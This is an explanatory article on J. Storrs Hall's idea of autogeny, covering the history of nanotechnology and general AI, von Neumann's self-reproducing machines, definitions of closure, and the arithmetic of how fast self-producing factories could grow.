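# Autogeny: self-production as a test of transformative technology

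## The claim that self-production makes a technology revolutionary

Autogeny is the ability of a system of machines or programs to make its own parts, and so to build more of itself. Living cells have it, and a machine shop that cuts parts for its own lathes has some of it. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall gave the word this technical sense in the late 2000s. He claimed that technologies with this ability can change society as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did, while those without it mostly just get better. He thought that nanotechnology and artificial intelligence had both started out aiming for autogeny and had both lost sight of it.

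Hall's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a doctorate from Rutgers University, a book on nanotechnology (*Nanofuture*, 2005), another on AI (*Beyond AI*, 2007), and the presidency of the Foresight Institute in 2009 and 2010. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the institute to promote nanotechnology in 1986, the year Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, his book about machines that build things atom by atom. Hall was therefore an advocate of the technologies he was judging, which is relevant to his explanation of why other people's research got the funding.

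Nanotechnology in the broad sense means manipulating the structure of matter at a scale of roughly 0.1 to 100 nanometres, where one nanometre is the length of two to twenty atoms in a row, according to Foresight Institute's *An overview of nanotechnology*. Drexler and Hall used the term more narrowly to mean molecular manufacturing, which is building products with machines that place atoms or molecules at chosen positions. General AI (often called AGI, for artificial general intelligence) is software that can learn and do the whole range of mental work that people do, unlike a program for one job such as chess. A transformative technology is one whose effect on society compares with that of the Industrial Revolution. Hall usually calls such a technology "revolutionary", which he contrasts with "evolutionary", meaning step-by-step improvement.

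### Two fields and one missing element

The main statement of the claim is Hall's short essay *Foresight — with Peripheral Vision*, from the last weeks of 2008. Hall wrote it to the Foresight Institute's members during a donation drive that ran until 31 December. The year follows from the order of posts in the institute's blog archive, where the essay comes after notices of a conference held on 15 and 16 November 2008 and before the news of Hall's appointment as president.

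Hall begins with AI in the 1960s, when Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy and others were trying to create a machine that could think and converse like a person. Funding then moved to applications, and by the 1980s the typical product was the expert system, a program that applied specialist knowledge to a practical problem. Hall blames the politics of research money for the move. He cites no sources for that history, but his argument depends only on the distinction between having a skill and being able to acquire one. We call a good human chess player intelligent because the player learned the game by watching, imitating and practising, whereas a chess program plays well because programmers worked out the skill and put it in. Hall says AI researchers had turned to building skills directly and had stopped studying how to build a machine that learns them.

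He thinks the same thing happened to nanotechnology two decades later. The original vision of productive machinery built to atomic precision fell out of favour, and researchers who claimed they could reach the same results by a shorter route took over. Both fields produced "something evolutionary instead of revolutionary", and the missing element in both was autogeny.

Hall's best example is a GPS unit from an electronics shop. It holds the map of a continent, plans routes, estimates arrival times, speaks English and understands a limited set of spoken commands. He rates it about as good as a human navigator and says it would have astonished an AI researcher of the 1960s. But owning one doesn't help anyone build the next AI device, and neither does owning a chess program or a house-cleaning robot. His nanotechnology example is the iPod, which could hold the text of ten tons of books but wouldn't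 help anyone build a machine to repair living cells.

Hall's vivid example conflates two tests. He asks whether the chess program built its own skill, but whether the GPS unit helps anyone build its successor. A program that taught itself chess from nothing would pass the first test and fail the second, because skill at chess is no use to an engineer. A program that wrote excellent code but learned nothing after its makers finished it would fail the first and pass the second. Hall counts both abilities as autogeny, but the claim about revolutions needs the second, because only that ability lets a technology speed up its own development.

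A year earlier, the philosopher Robert Sparrow had criticized enthusiasts for nanotechnology in *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious* (2007) for promising a technology that will change the world while also presenting it as nothing very new. This criticism applies less to Hall than to most, because he names a property that is supposed to distinguish revolutionary technologies from familiar ones and concedes that the nanotechnology then on sale lacked it.

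### The two legs of nanotechnology

In 2009 Hall's institute, the Foresight Institute, announced a conference to mark twenty years since its first one. The announcement, *Foresight 2010*, stated the nanotechnology half of the diagnosis more sharply. It said the vision of 1989 combined work at atomic scale and precision with autogenous systems. Living things differ from non-living ones in the same two ways, since they have atomically precise mechanisms and they reproduce.

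Techniques for observing and manipulating molecules, the first leg, were far ahead of 1989, and by some definitions the latest two generations of computer processors already were nanotechnology. The second leg, self-production, had been "sorely neglected" except by researchers from biology. They routinely used self-producing molecular components, such as polymerases, the enzymes that cells use to copy their genetic material, while researchers from chemistry and surface physics did not.

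The second leg matters because without self-replication, molecular manufacturing could only make microscopic amounts of product, as Hall pointed out in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, a draft of work he published in 1999. The simplest robot arm he considers places about a hundred atoms a second. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so one such arm would need some sixteen trillion years to build a one-gram object. Making anything large enough for a person to pick up would take an enormous number of arms, and the only plausible way to get that many is to have arms build more arms.

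Hall went further and said that self-replication had been the point of nanotechnology from the start. In Foresight Institute's *The other half of nanotech*, he wrote that nanotechnology as a revolutionary technology was "never only about the very small". He cited the physicist Richard Feynman, whose 1959 talk *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* is the usual starting point for histories of the field. On Hall's reading, Feynman's route starts with a desktop machine that can replicate itself, continues through smaller and smaller copies, and reaches the handling of atoms only at the end.

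Supporters and sceptics of Drexler's radical version of nanotechnology agreed that mainstream research was not pursuing it. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* distinguished this version from incremental and evolutionary nanotechnology, such as better solid-state lasers and targeted drug delivery, and placed the excitement of the time in the latter two categories. The Foresight Institute complained that the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal research programme, had rejected molecular nanotechnology on the basis of false arguments. *It's a Smaller World*, a sceptical article in Project Syndicate, reported without concern that no government-funded research was going into assemblers, Drexler's term for atom-placing machines, and that nobody really knew how to build one.

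Hall attributes the neglect to money and fashion. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, attributed it to chemistry, and argued in a public dispute with Drexler between 2001 and 2003 that such assemblers could never work. If Smalley was right, the field abandoned them because they were unworkable, rather than forgetting them.

### Feedback and the size of the exponent

Self-production matters to Hall because it allows exponential growth. A process has positive feedback when its output increases its rate, as when interest left in a savings account earns more interest. If each unit of productive capacity adds the same fraction to itself every year, the total grows exponentially, doubling at equal intervals.

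Economies already grow exponentially, as the Foresight Institute concedes in its announcement, so exponential growth would be revolutionary only at a faster rate. Since the Industrial Revolution, economies have grown by up to 7% a year, while computing capability has grown by up to 70% a year, in line with Moore's Law (the long-running trend for chips to hold ever more components). A quantity growing at 7% a year doubles in about ten years, while one growing at 70% doubles in about sixteen months and is about two hundred times larger after ten years. Hall suggests that manufacturing and intellectual work might move from the first rate to the second.

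These figures show how big a change he had in mind, but they are weak evidence about its cause. Growth in computing reached 70% a year even though the factories relied on people and purchased equipment, and no computer built another from scratch. Very fast growth evidently doesn't require autogeny in the full sense.

### Five phases

On 16 January 2010, at the anniversary conference, Hall fitted the idea into a general scheme. *Roadmaps to Nanotech and AGI* divided the history of a powerful new technology into five phases. The first is an inspiration, usually something in nature that already does the job. Theory comes next, followed by a period of experiment. At the technical takeoff, a device first performs the technology's essential function. The economic takeoff comes later, when the technology pays for itself in widespread use.

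| Technology | Inspiration | Theory | Experiment | Technical takeoff | Economic takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam power | Horses | Discovery of the atmosphere | Newcomen's engine, coal-mine pumps | Watt, machine tools, high pressure | Railroads, steamships, factories |
| Air transport | Birds | Aerodynamics of lift | Lilienthal, gliders, wind tunnel | Wright brothers, wing-warping | Airmail, fighters, passenger service |
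| Computers | Manual calculation | Jacquard, Hollerith, Turing | Data processing, ENIAC | Von Neumann architecture | Computerized engineering, accounting, databases |
| Nanotechnology | Life | Molecular biology, chemistry, mechanical engineering | Nanodevices, positional chemistry | Molecular machine tools | Nanofactories, cheap super-materials |
| General AI | Brains | Computation, control theory, neuroscience | Software, networks, complex systems | Self-improving software | Trainable AI, useful robots, robot cars |

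Autogeny becomes relevant in the fourth phase, technical takeoff. A takeoff proves that the concept works, gives engineers something to practise on and attracts money; Hall calls it a crack in the dam. He thinks the exact route to takeoff matters little, because engineers will do everything differently afterwards. In his view, they should understand the properties of the takeoff point itself, and "for many technologies, autogeny is the key".

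Several entries in the technical takeoff column illustrate what he means. Machine tools make parts for machine tools. The von Neumann architecture stores programs in the same form as data, so one program can write or alter another. Molecular machine tools and self-improving software would also fit the pattern, though both were forecasts in 2010. The aircraft row does not fit, because aeroplanes do not build aeroplanes, and the entry there, wing-warping, is the Wright brothers' method of steering by twisting the wings.

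Hall's "many" allows for that exception, but exceptions are a problem for anyone who wants to use autogeny as the dividing line. Another appears in his later *Nanotechnology* (Hall, 2024), a primer for policymakers, which opens by listing agriculture, the printing press, and computers as the technologies that substantially changed the human condition. The printing press is the exception because it does not reproduce itself, as crops do. Whether computers pass the test depends on what counts as the technology. A GPS unit does not help anyone design a GPS unit, so it fails as a gadget. But it is also a small computer, and engineers design computers on computers, so it partly passes as an example of computing.

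### The forecast

In the 2008 essay Hall saw some movement back to the centre in both fields. A conference series on general AI, endorsed by AI's main professional association, was going into its second year. In nanotechnology, Foresight and the research organization Battelle had drawn up a roadmap for productive nanosystems, and there was some grant money for mechanosynthesis, the use of mechanical positioning to make chemical bonds. Based on these developments, Hall expected "the loop to close in AI sometime in the next decade" and in nanotechnology in the decade after that, though he admitted that the prediction was risky. Depending on how one counts the decades, the AI deadline fell between 2018 and 2020, and the nanotechnology deadline falls between 2028 and 2030. Hall offers no calculation for either.

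Others expected nanotechnology and AI to arrive closer together. In a talk published by Self-Aware Systems (2007), the speaker defined productive nanotechnology as the ability to build atomic-scale devices that can copy themselves and build other such devices. The speaker predicted that whichever technology came first, the other would follow within a few years. Nanotechnology would supply computers powerful enough for brute-force methods such as modelling the human brain, and AI would solve the remaining engineering problems of nanotechnology.

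Hall also names four other technologies that could support a self-producing loop. Biotechnology already rests on one, the reproduction of living things. Software can support autogeny at several levels short of true AI. Robotics would support it if robots replaced factory workers, especially in factories that make humanoid worker robots, since that would take people out of the loop. Desktop fabricators, small machines that make parts to order, apply the same idea on a smaller scale. He expected the 2010s to be a decade of experiment for them, as the 1980s had been for personal computers, and saw a fairly straightforward path from there to nanofactories. He wrote that once such loops took hold, virtually everything would begin to change at the speed of Moore's Law.

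Biotechnology is a problem for the claim that self-production makes a technology revolutionary. If its self-production loop was already closed before anyone had a use for it, and manufacturing was still not growing at 70% a year in 2008, then a closed loop is not enough. The loop must also run fast and make things that people want in quantity.

### An older idea under a newer word

Hall credits the mathematician John von Neumann with the basic theory of self-reproducing machines in the 1940s. He also discusses a 1980 NASA study in which factories would make parts for robots that would in turn build factories and mine raw materials. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) traces Hall's 1999 design back through Drexler's work of 1991 and 1992 to the NASA study.

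The AI version of the claim has its own history. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) discuss an "intelligence explosion", in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far beyond human ability. They cite earlier discussions of the idea by Alan Turing, I. J. Good and von Neumann. In the months when Hall was writing his letter, the economist Hanson and the AI theorist Yudkowsky were arguing online about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly.

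Some critics also questioned the focus on manufacturing. One, on the blog Soft Machines, whose slogan was "Matter is not digital", wanted advocates of radical nanotechnology to worry less about how to manufacture their devices and more about how the devices would function. Christine Peterson of Foresight replied that improved manufacturing has to come first, because more capable devices cannot be built without it, which is close to Hall's claim. A similar exchange followed Yudkowsky's *Total Nano Domination*. Yudkowsky wrote that he worried about nanotechnology and not about car manufacturing because, for a factory that builds from atoms, the environment is an unlimited supply of perfectly machined spare parts. A commenter replied that one cannot bond just any atom to any other and get something useful.

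The word, at least, is mostly Hall's. In 2008 he presented a paper on an "autogenous cognitive architecture" at the first conference on general AI. In a later post for the Foresight Institute, he explained that "autogenous" was already a word and that he had "merely specialized it to this technical meaning".

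## What it means for a technology to make more of itself

The theory behind autogeny goes back to a September 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, in which von Neumann asked whether a machine could build an exact copy of itself out of simple parts. He imagined the machine in a reservoir where about a dozen kinds of part float in large numbers. The parts he described in other talks of the period included switches, rigid girders, "muscles" that contract, and tools that weld parts together or cut them apart.

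A common objection to self-reproducing machines is that, to build a copy, a machine would need an endless description of itself. The description is part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of the description, and so on. The 1980 NASA study discusses this and several other objections to machine reproduction in its chapter *Theoretical Background*.

Von Neumann avoided the regress with a machine that has four components:

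- The constructor (A) reads coded instructions for any machine and builds that machine from the parts around it.
- The copier (B) duplicates a set of instructions without acting on them.
- The controller (C) switches the constructor and the copier on in turn.
- The instructions describe A, B and C, but they do not describe themselves.

The controller first starts the constructor, which follows the instructions and builds a new A, B and C. This new machine is complete except for the instructions. The controller then starts the copier, which duplicates the instructions and puts the duplicate into the new machine. Finally, the controller releases the new machine, which is now identical to the original. This avoids the regress because the copier duplicates the instructions as a string of marks, without following them, so they don't need to include a description of themselves.

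Cells turned out to work in much the same way. Freitas and Merkle match the constructor to ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions, and the copier to DNA polymerase, which duplicates DNA. The controller corresponds to the molecules that switch genes on and off. The match is loose, since cells have complications that the scheme lacks, but cells do both follow the instructions in DNA and copy them, as von Neumann's machine does with its own instructions.

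The scheme also allows for a product other than the machine itself. If the instructions describe another machine, D, as well as A, B and C, each generation makes a D along with its offspring. This matters in practice, because a machine that made only copies of itself would be useless.

Von Neumann worked out the floating machine only informally and left out force and energy. He later gave a rigorous treatment in an abstract setting, an endless grid of squares that can each be in any of 29 states. The NASA team thought the grid was of little use to engineers, since building something in it is a form of information processing. Half a century after the 1948 lecture, Hall remarked that nobody had yet produced a detailed design for the physical version.

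### A threshold of complexity

Living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over the course of evolution they have produced more complicated ones. This conflicts with a natural intuition that a machine can only build machines simpler than itself. A machine tool is more complicated than the things people make with it, and a machine that builds another machine needs a full description of its product plus rules for carrying out the work, so it seems that the parent must be more complicated than its product.

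In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which Arthur Burks published in 1966, von Neumann proposed a threshold to resolve the conflict. Machines below some minimum level of complexity can make only simpler machines, while those above it can make machines at least as complex as themselves, and the process can become "explosive". He thought a machine built from one or two dozen kinds of simple part would need millions of parts to reach the threshold.

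This is a conjecture, and the number in it is a guess. Von Neumann said he had no good estimate of it. He also had no measure of complexity, by which he meant the difficulty of a machine's operations rather than the intricacy of the machine. As he pointed out, the number also depends on what counts as a part. According to Freitas and Merkle, a molecular robot arm that Drexler designed on paper has about fifty parts if one counts components and about four million if one counts atoms. The true minimum may also be lower than von Neumann's approach suggests. His constructor can build any machine from the available parts, which McMullin, a later critic, has called absurd overkill for a machine that only needs to build itself.

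Von Neumann acknowledged that choosing the parts is difficult, because parts that are too large define the problem away, while starting from atoms means getting stuck on questions of physics. The NASA team gave a good example of parts that are too large, a robot that duplicates itself just by inserting a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. But von Neumann's own machine is supplied with ready-made switches and muscles, and he admitted that assuming them left out half of the problem, perhaps the more important half.

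### Hall's graph

Autogeny covers some of that missing half because it requires a technology to make its own parts. Hall's informal definition, in a Foresight Institute post, adds that the system can assemble those parts or replace them as needed.

Hall had already given a formal definition in his 1999 draft, where he used the term "self-replicating". He draws a production system as a graph, a set of points (vertices) joined by arrows (edges). Each vertex stands for a kind of machine. An ordinary arrow, or product edge, shows material or parts passing from one machine to another. A capital edge shows that a machine builds machines of the kind at the arrow's tip. The system is self-replicating if every vertex has at least one capital edge that ends there and starts inside the system, which means the system contains a builder for every kind of machine in it.

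Hall's own factory has two kinds of machine. The parts fabricator, a molecular version of a milling machine, makes rigid parts smaller than itself. The parts assembler, a robot, puts those parts together into machines with moving joints and can work on objects larger than itself. Hall separated the two jobs because, in current practice, moderately complex machines can make parts smaller than themselves but not whole machines of their own size.

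A minimal version of this factory has three edges inside it:

- a product edge from fabricator to assembler, for the parts
- a capital edge from assembler to fabricator, because the assembler builds new fabricators
- a capital edge from the assembler back to itself, because it also builds new assemblers

Both vertices have a capital edge ending at them, so the factory passes. Now suppose the assembler cannot handle one delicate component of the fabricator, which removes the edge from assembler to fabricator. The assembler still builds assemblers, but nothing builds fabricators, so the factory fails the definition. It also fails in practice. If it starts with one machine of each kind, and the fabricator makes enough parts for one new machine a day, the factory has 101 assemblers after a hundred days. Nearly all of them are idle for lack of parts, and production stops when the only fabricator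 wears out.

If we remove the product edge, the assembler has to get its parts from outside and the fabricators are useless. The factory still passes, though, because both capital edges are still there. Even an assembler alone in a warehouse full of parts passes.

Hall recommends starting with a machine that has a capital edge to itself, which he calls a self-replicating kernel. His factory begins as a small framework, one assembly robot and a pile of parts. The robot builds a fabricator, which then supplies the parts, and each later stage adds machinery to make something the earlier stages needed ready-made from a cruder input. A system can also make more of itself without a kernel. In the mature version of Hall's factory, robots and assembly lines build each other, and neither builds its own kind.

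A system can meet this definition even if it takes inputs from outside, including control. Allowing materials and energy makes sense because living things also reproduce by making another organism out of the inert matter around them. As the NASA chapter recalls, the mathematician John Kemeny observed in 1955 that if reproduction meant creating an object out of nothing, human beings could not reproduce either.

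Control is more debatable. Hall's simplest design is a robot arm with a receiver that carries out broadcast instructions. The arm can build another arm and receiver, so it makes all of its own machinery, and an on-board computer would just be more machinery to build. Drexler, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, sees outside help as a safety feature. A blacksmith can use his tools to make a duplicate set, but the tools do nothing without his skill and muscle. Drexler called such systems "autoproductive" to distinguish them from self-replicating ones, and argued that using only autoproductive systems is enough for safety. Freitas and Merkle complained that the word suggests the opposite of what he meant. Hall's definition doesn't make this distinction, at least for control, so a system that stops when its operators stop can still be self-replicating.

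### Related ideas that are easy to confuse with autogeny

A living cell does more than autogeny requires, because it constantly breaks down and remakes its own parts. Biologists call this autopoiesis. In the same Foresight post, Hall compares an autopoietic system to the Ship of Theseus, which keeps its identity while its planks change. An autogenous system can make its own parts but need not keep replacing them, so it can be an ordinary permanent object, and somebody outside may have to fix it when it breaks. Hall's factory is autopoietic while it grows, since later machines replace the inefficient early ones, and only autogenous after that. He thought autogeny was enough for the early stages of engineering and a useful halfway point towards systems as robust as life.

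Repair is therefore a separate ability from self-production. Freitas and Zachary (1981), in a paper on lunar factories, distinguished five things a self-replicating system might do: make useful products, make a complete copy of itself, grow larger, become more complex, and repair itself. A designer can leave some of them out. They designed a single factory that expands across the Moon's surface without producing separate offspring. This is still autogeny, because the factory makes the machinery it adds.

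Hall also distinguishes replication from reproduction, following a 1997 paper by Sipper. Replication makes a planned copy, with no variation. Reproduction involves variation that offspring can inherit, so it leads to evolution. Von Neumann's machine could do both in principle. A random error in its description of the product D would produce offspring that still reproduce but make a different product, while an error in the description of A, B or C would usually leave the offspring sterile. Engineers normally want only replication. Freitas and Merkle consider evolution highly undesirable in molecular machines, and they think designers can make replicators inherently safe but probably can't do the same for most things that reproduce.

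In self-assembly, parts come together without being placed one by one, as the parts of a virus do. Hall wanted to use this in his factory, with bolts fitted so well to their holes that a robot arm could hold one up, let go and leave it to screw itself in. But the bolts still have to be made, so self-assembly is only part of self-production.

Self-copying means duplicating information, such as a program, onto hardware that something else has made. It is easy to achieve, since a theorem from the 1930s shows that one can rewrite any program to print a copy of itself before doing anything else. Von Neumann's copier, B, only copies information, so without the constructor it would never produce a second machine.

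### Five test cases

A growing crystal makes more crystal, and one could draw it as a kernel, a surface that turns loose molecules into more surface. Von Neumann noticed that any naive definition of self-reproduction includes crystals, though nobody wants to count them. He excluded them by requiring that offspring inherit mutations. This suited his purpose because, as *From Idea to Reality*, a history of attempts to build self-reproducing machines, explains, he wanted evolution to produce automata complex enough to solve real problems. Hall can't use the same requirement, because he is interested in replication without variation. He has to rely instead on the requirement that a system make its own parts, which a crystal fails because all of its molecules arrive ready-made.

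A virus alone fails the test because it has instructions but no constructor. It depends on the ribosomes of the cell it infects, so in Hall's graph the capital edge that ends at the virus starts at the cell. The virus and the cell pass together, but the cell would also pass without the virus. The introduction to Freitas and Merkle's book gives a similar example from Stewart, who suggested that a letter is a self-replicating machine in an environment of photocopiers.

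Whether a machine shop passes the test depends on how it is equipped. Von Neumann thought it possible in principle to set up a shop that could copy any machine, given enough time and raw material. A shop passes if its lathes, mills and grinders can together make every part of one another and a robot in the shop can assemble them. It may still buy steel and electricity and employ machinists to direct the work. But a real shop also buys motors, bearings and electronic controls. It still passes if these count as feedstock, meaning what a system takes ready-made from its surroundings, but fails if they count as machines within the system.

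A whole economy looks like a much clearer success. Freitas and Merkle quote Friedman, who pointed out that the factories of the United States as a whole clearly can produce more factories, "or where else did they come from?" Some people object that an economy includes human beings and would soon stop if they had no children. Freitas and Merkle reply that medicine might abolish ageing, so that a population without children could run the factories indefinitely. This reply misses the point, because the factories would still depend on people they did not make. Freitas and Merkle also reply that a system which builds all of its own structure is self-replicating regardless of who controls it. Samuel Butler made much the same argument in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, where he wrote that nobody denies that red clover has a reproductive system just because it needs the bumblebee. Freitas and Merkle's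 second reply is correct under Hall's definition, but it means that an economy of hand tools and blacksmiths was self-replicating too.

Freitas and Merkle also mention Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which turned ore, coal and rubber from Ford's own mines and plantations into finished cars. They credit it with making nearly every part of a car. But cars do not build car factories, so assessing autogeny requires knowing how many of the presses, furnaces and cranes at River Rouge were made there. The car figures do not measure this.

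The last case is a program that copies itself onto rented computers. If the system is only the program, it has a capital edge to itself and passes the test, with computers as its feedstock. If the system includes the computers that run the program, it fails because nothing inside it builds a computer. It still fails if the program earns the money for the rent, because paying for a machine is different from making one. If buying a machine counted as making it, a bakery that bought a second oven with its profits would be autogenous, as would almost every successful business, and the word would no longer distinguish between technologies. Copying also differs physically from producing, since a program that spreads to a thousand available computers doesn't add to the number of computers.

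These cases show a weakness in the definition. Whether a system qualifies depends on where one draws its boundary, and with rich enough surroundings almost anything does. The fuse-inserting robot qualifies in a room full of robots without fuses. Freitas and Merkle add a falling domino, which "replicates" along a row of dominoes already stood on end. No rule for drawing boundaries will solve this, because every system needs some surroundings. One can instead ask how much a system takes from them. The NASA study report *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) arranged its milestones this way. Engineers would first build a system that duplicates itself from finished parts and subassemblies, then one that needs only processed materials, and then one that needs only raw materials.

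### Closure

Closure is the share of a production system's needs that it supplies itself. The basic question for Freitas and Merkle is whether what a system can produce equals or exceeds what it consists of and consumes. They list matter, energy and information as the three requirements, and treat making parts as a problem within them. Labour appears in their scheme mainly as a source of control, but people in factories also carry, clean and repair things, so it should be listed separately.

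| Closure of | What the system has to do for itself | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Obtain and refine every substance in its structure | Human beings have to eat vitamin C because their bodies cannot make it |
| Parts | Make every component | A factory buys its microchips and ball bearings |
| Energy | Generate enough power, in the right forms | A machine shop runs on the public grid |
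| Information | Hold the plans and control every process | Operators on Earth direct a factory on the Moon |
| Labour | Do all the handling, repair and supervision | A blacksmith swings the hammer |

Just as a plant takes in sunlight, water and minerals, a fully closed factory would still take in ore and sunlight from its surroundings. It would collect and process them without help, so nobody would have to deliver anything.

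A system can do very well on one line of the table and badly on another. Freitas and Merkle cite computer viruses as proof that an artificial replicator can reach 100% information closure, since no one has to direct them, but the viruses' materials closure is zero. The broadcast-controlled robot arm, at least in theory, builds all of its own machinery but has no control of its own. A single overall percentage would hide this difference, which is a reason to be suspicious when somebody calls a machine "90% self-replicating" without saying 90% of what.

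Even for parts alone, the NASA team asked separately whether a factory can make every part, whether it can make enough of each, and whether it can make them fast enough. A workshop might be able to make every component of its own lathe but produce bearings so slowly that the rest of its equipment stands idle.

Closing the gaps is hard because each solution tends to create new ones. If the factory cannot make its own bearings, the designers add a bearing grinder. The grinder needs abrasive wheels, so they add a kiln, and the kiln needs heating elements. The NASA team expected designers to repeat this process many times. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a 2015 conference paper, states that the factory has to make every component of itself and all the tools for making those components. The paper recommends standard parts because every different component adds its own set of manufacturing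 processes.

### What an incomplete system can do

Partial closure is still valuable. Suppose a factory makes a share *c* of its own machinery by mass and imports the rest. Each tonne of new machinery then needs 1 − *c* tonnes of imports, so each imported tonne is enough for 1/(1 − *c*) tonnes of machinery. The formula, which Freitas and Merkle take from Friedman, gives 10 tonnes at 90% closure, 25 tonnes at 96% and 100 tonnes at 99%.

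Going from 90% to 99% therefore cuts imports tenfold, just as going from nothing to 90% does. For a factory on the Moon, where every imported kilogram has to come by rocket, such cuts would decide whether the project is affordable. Several early studies of manufacturing in space concluded that 90 to 96% was attainable, but for factories that made other products rather than copies of themselves.

Mass is the natural measure for somebody paying for rockets, but it understates how dependent the factory is. The last few per cent are usually the hardest things to make. Engineers call them "vitamin parts", and microchips are at the top of everyone's list, according to Friedman. A factory cannot run without control chips, however little they weigh. But making even a few ounces of chips takes many tonnes of equipment, which the factory would also have to reproduce, and doing so would remove only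 a tiny fraction of its imports by mass. So it may be sensible to stop at 99% and keep buying chips.

Freitas and Merkle think molecular machinery would avoid this problem because its parts would be much closer in size to the machines that make them. They compare a chip-making machine, which would take about 24 days to produce its own mass in chips, with Drexler's robot arm, which has been designed but not built. They say the arm could produce its own mass in about four seconds if it placed a million atoms a second. At the hundred atoms a second that Hall assumed for his simplest design, it would need about eleven hours.

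The more serious limit is on growth. If imports arrive at a constant rate of *m* tonnes a year, the factory can never add more than *m*/(1 − *c*) tonnes of machinery a year, however large it becomes. For example, a 100-tonne factory with 96% closure might be able to double its mass every year if it had all the parts it needed. If it imports 40 tonnes of parts a year and, for simplicity, cannot store unused parts, it can add at most 40/0.04, or 1,000, tonnes of machinery a year.

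| Year | Mass at start (tonnes) | Imports needed to double | Mass added | Mass at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 200 | 8 | 200 | 400 |
| 3 | 400 | 16 | 400 | 800 |
| 4 | 800 | 32 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 64 | 1,000 | 2,600 |
| 6 | 2,600 | 104 | 1,000 | 3,600 |
| 7 | 3,600 | 144 | 1,000 | 4,600 |

Growth is exponential for the first four years, when the imports hardly seem to matter, and linear from the fifth year on. Increasing closure to 99% would raise the ceiling to 4,000 tonnes a year, which would allow two more years of doubling before growth became linear.

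To keep doubling, the factory would need outside suppliers to double its supply of parts each time. That may be easy for a long while if the factory is small and the economy around it is large, since a few thousand extra chips make no difference to the world's chip industry. But eventually the factory can grow no faster than the industries that supply it. The factory in the table still meets Hall's definition if the imported parts count as feedstock, because it has a builder for every kind of machine in it. A system can therefore pass his test without having the exponential growth that made self-production matter to him.

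The same arithmetic applies to inputs that have no mass. If each new machine takes a hundred hours of skilled work and the workforce stays the same size, the factory adds the same number of machines every year, even if it makes all its own parts. Hardware limits the self-copying program in the same way. The program can fill the existing computers almost at once, but after that the number of copies can rise only as fast as people install new computers or find ways to run more copies on each.

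## How fast a self-producing system grows

A fixed supply of imported parts eventually turns exponential growth into linear growth. If a system always has enough parts, materials and energy, its growth depends on how long a machine takes to build another machine. Hall worked out the consequences with a very simple model in his 1999 draft.

### Generation time

A machine in Hall's model has *n* operating units, such as robot arms. Each unit performs *a* basic operations per second, such as attaching one atom, and building the whole machine takes *s* operations. The machine performs *na* operations per second, so the number of seconds it needs to copy itself is

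*g* = *s*/(*na*)

This is its generation time. If every copy starts work on completion and none break down, the number of machines doubles every *g* seconds.

Suppose a machine with one arm takes a million operations to build, and the arm performs ten a second. The machine copies itself in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Adding a second arm doubles its speed, but if the two-armed machine also takes twice as many operations to build, the generation time is still about 28 hours. Hall concluded that a replicator gains nothing from simply having more of the same equipment.

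That is only true if the second arm doubles the size of the whole machine. If 400,000 of the million operations go into a controller that both arms can share, the two-armed machine takes 1.6 million operations to build and copies itself in 80,000 seconds. More arms would bring the time closer to 60,000 seconds but never below it, so sharing the controller saves some time, but not much.

Specialised equipment can do far better. Suppose the engineer adds a tool to the original machine that only makes bolts, takes 100,000 operations to build and performs 100 operations a second. The machine now takes 1.1 million operations to build and can perform 110 a second, which cuts the generation time to 10,000 seconds. But this assumes the arm and the tool are both always busy, which is true only if about nine tenths of the work is making bolts. If bolts are half of the work, the arm still has to perform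 550,000 operations at 10 a second, so copying takes 55,000 seconds and the tool is idle for most of that time.

Living cells provide a rough check on the formula. The ribosomes that build a cell's proteins also build the proteins for new ribosomes. In the bacterium *E. coli*, a ribosome contains about 7,400 amino acids and can join about 21 per second, so it needs about six minutes to make its own protein (Széliová, Müller and Zanghellini, 2024, *Costs of ribosomal RNA stabilization affect ribosome composition at maximum growth rate*). But *E. coli* takes about 20 minutes to double, even with plenty of nutrients (Mehta and Kondev, 2025, *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?*). One reason is that ribosomes also have to build the rest of the cell's proteins. Anyone using the formula has to count everything that needs copying, including parts that are easy to overlook.

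Growth also depends on when a new machine starts to contribute. Freitas and Merkle consider a factory in which each finished part of a copy goes to work at once, as a lathe could in a half-built workshop. If the first half of a copy starts work halfway through the cycle, it has built a quarter of another machine by the end, so the total is 2.25 machines instead of 2. As the parts get smaller, the total approaches *e*, or about 2.72, and the doubling time falls to 69% of a cycle. After twenty cycles, this factory has about 460 times as much machinery as one whose copies must be complete before they start work. Delays have the opposite effect. If new machines need a whole cycle of preparation before they can build anything, as young rabbits need time to mature, there are about ten thousand machines after twenty cycles instead of a million.

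### From 69 days to 34 milliseconds

Hall applied his formula to two imaginary machines, which he chose as extremes. Nobody has built either, and all their sizes and speeds are assumptions.

The simple machine is the robot arm that follows broadcast instructions. Hall assumes that it consists of 10⁷ atoms, takes 10,000 small steps to place each atom, and can make a million steps a second. It therefore places a hundred atoms a second and copies itself in 10⁵ seconds, again about 28 hours. Hall then asks how long it would take to reach "macroscopic" output, which he arbitrarily defines as 10²⁰ atoms a second. In diamond this is about half a cubic millimetre a second, enough to make a one-gram object in about eight minutes. This output would require 10¹⁸ arms. Starting from a single arm, that would take 60 doublings, or about 69 days.

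The complex machine is a factory with about a hundred molecular mills, which are assembly lines that each make one kind of part. Parts move along a conveyor at ten metres a second, past stations ten nanometres apart that each add one atom. Each mill makes a billion parts a second. The factory contains 2 × 10¹² atoms, 200,000 times as many as the arm, but it places 10¹⁵ atoms a second, ten trillion times as many as the arm does. It copies itself in two milliseconds and reaches macroscopic output after only 17 generations, or 34 milliseconds.

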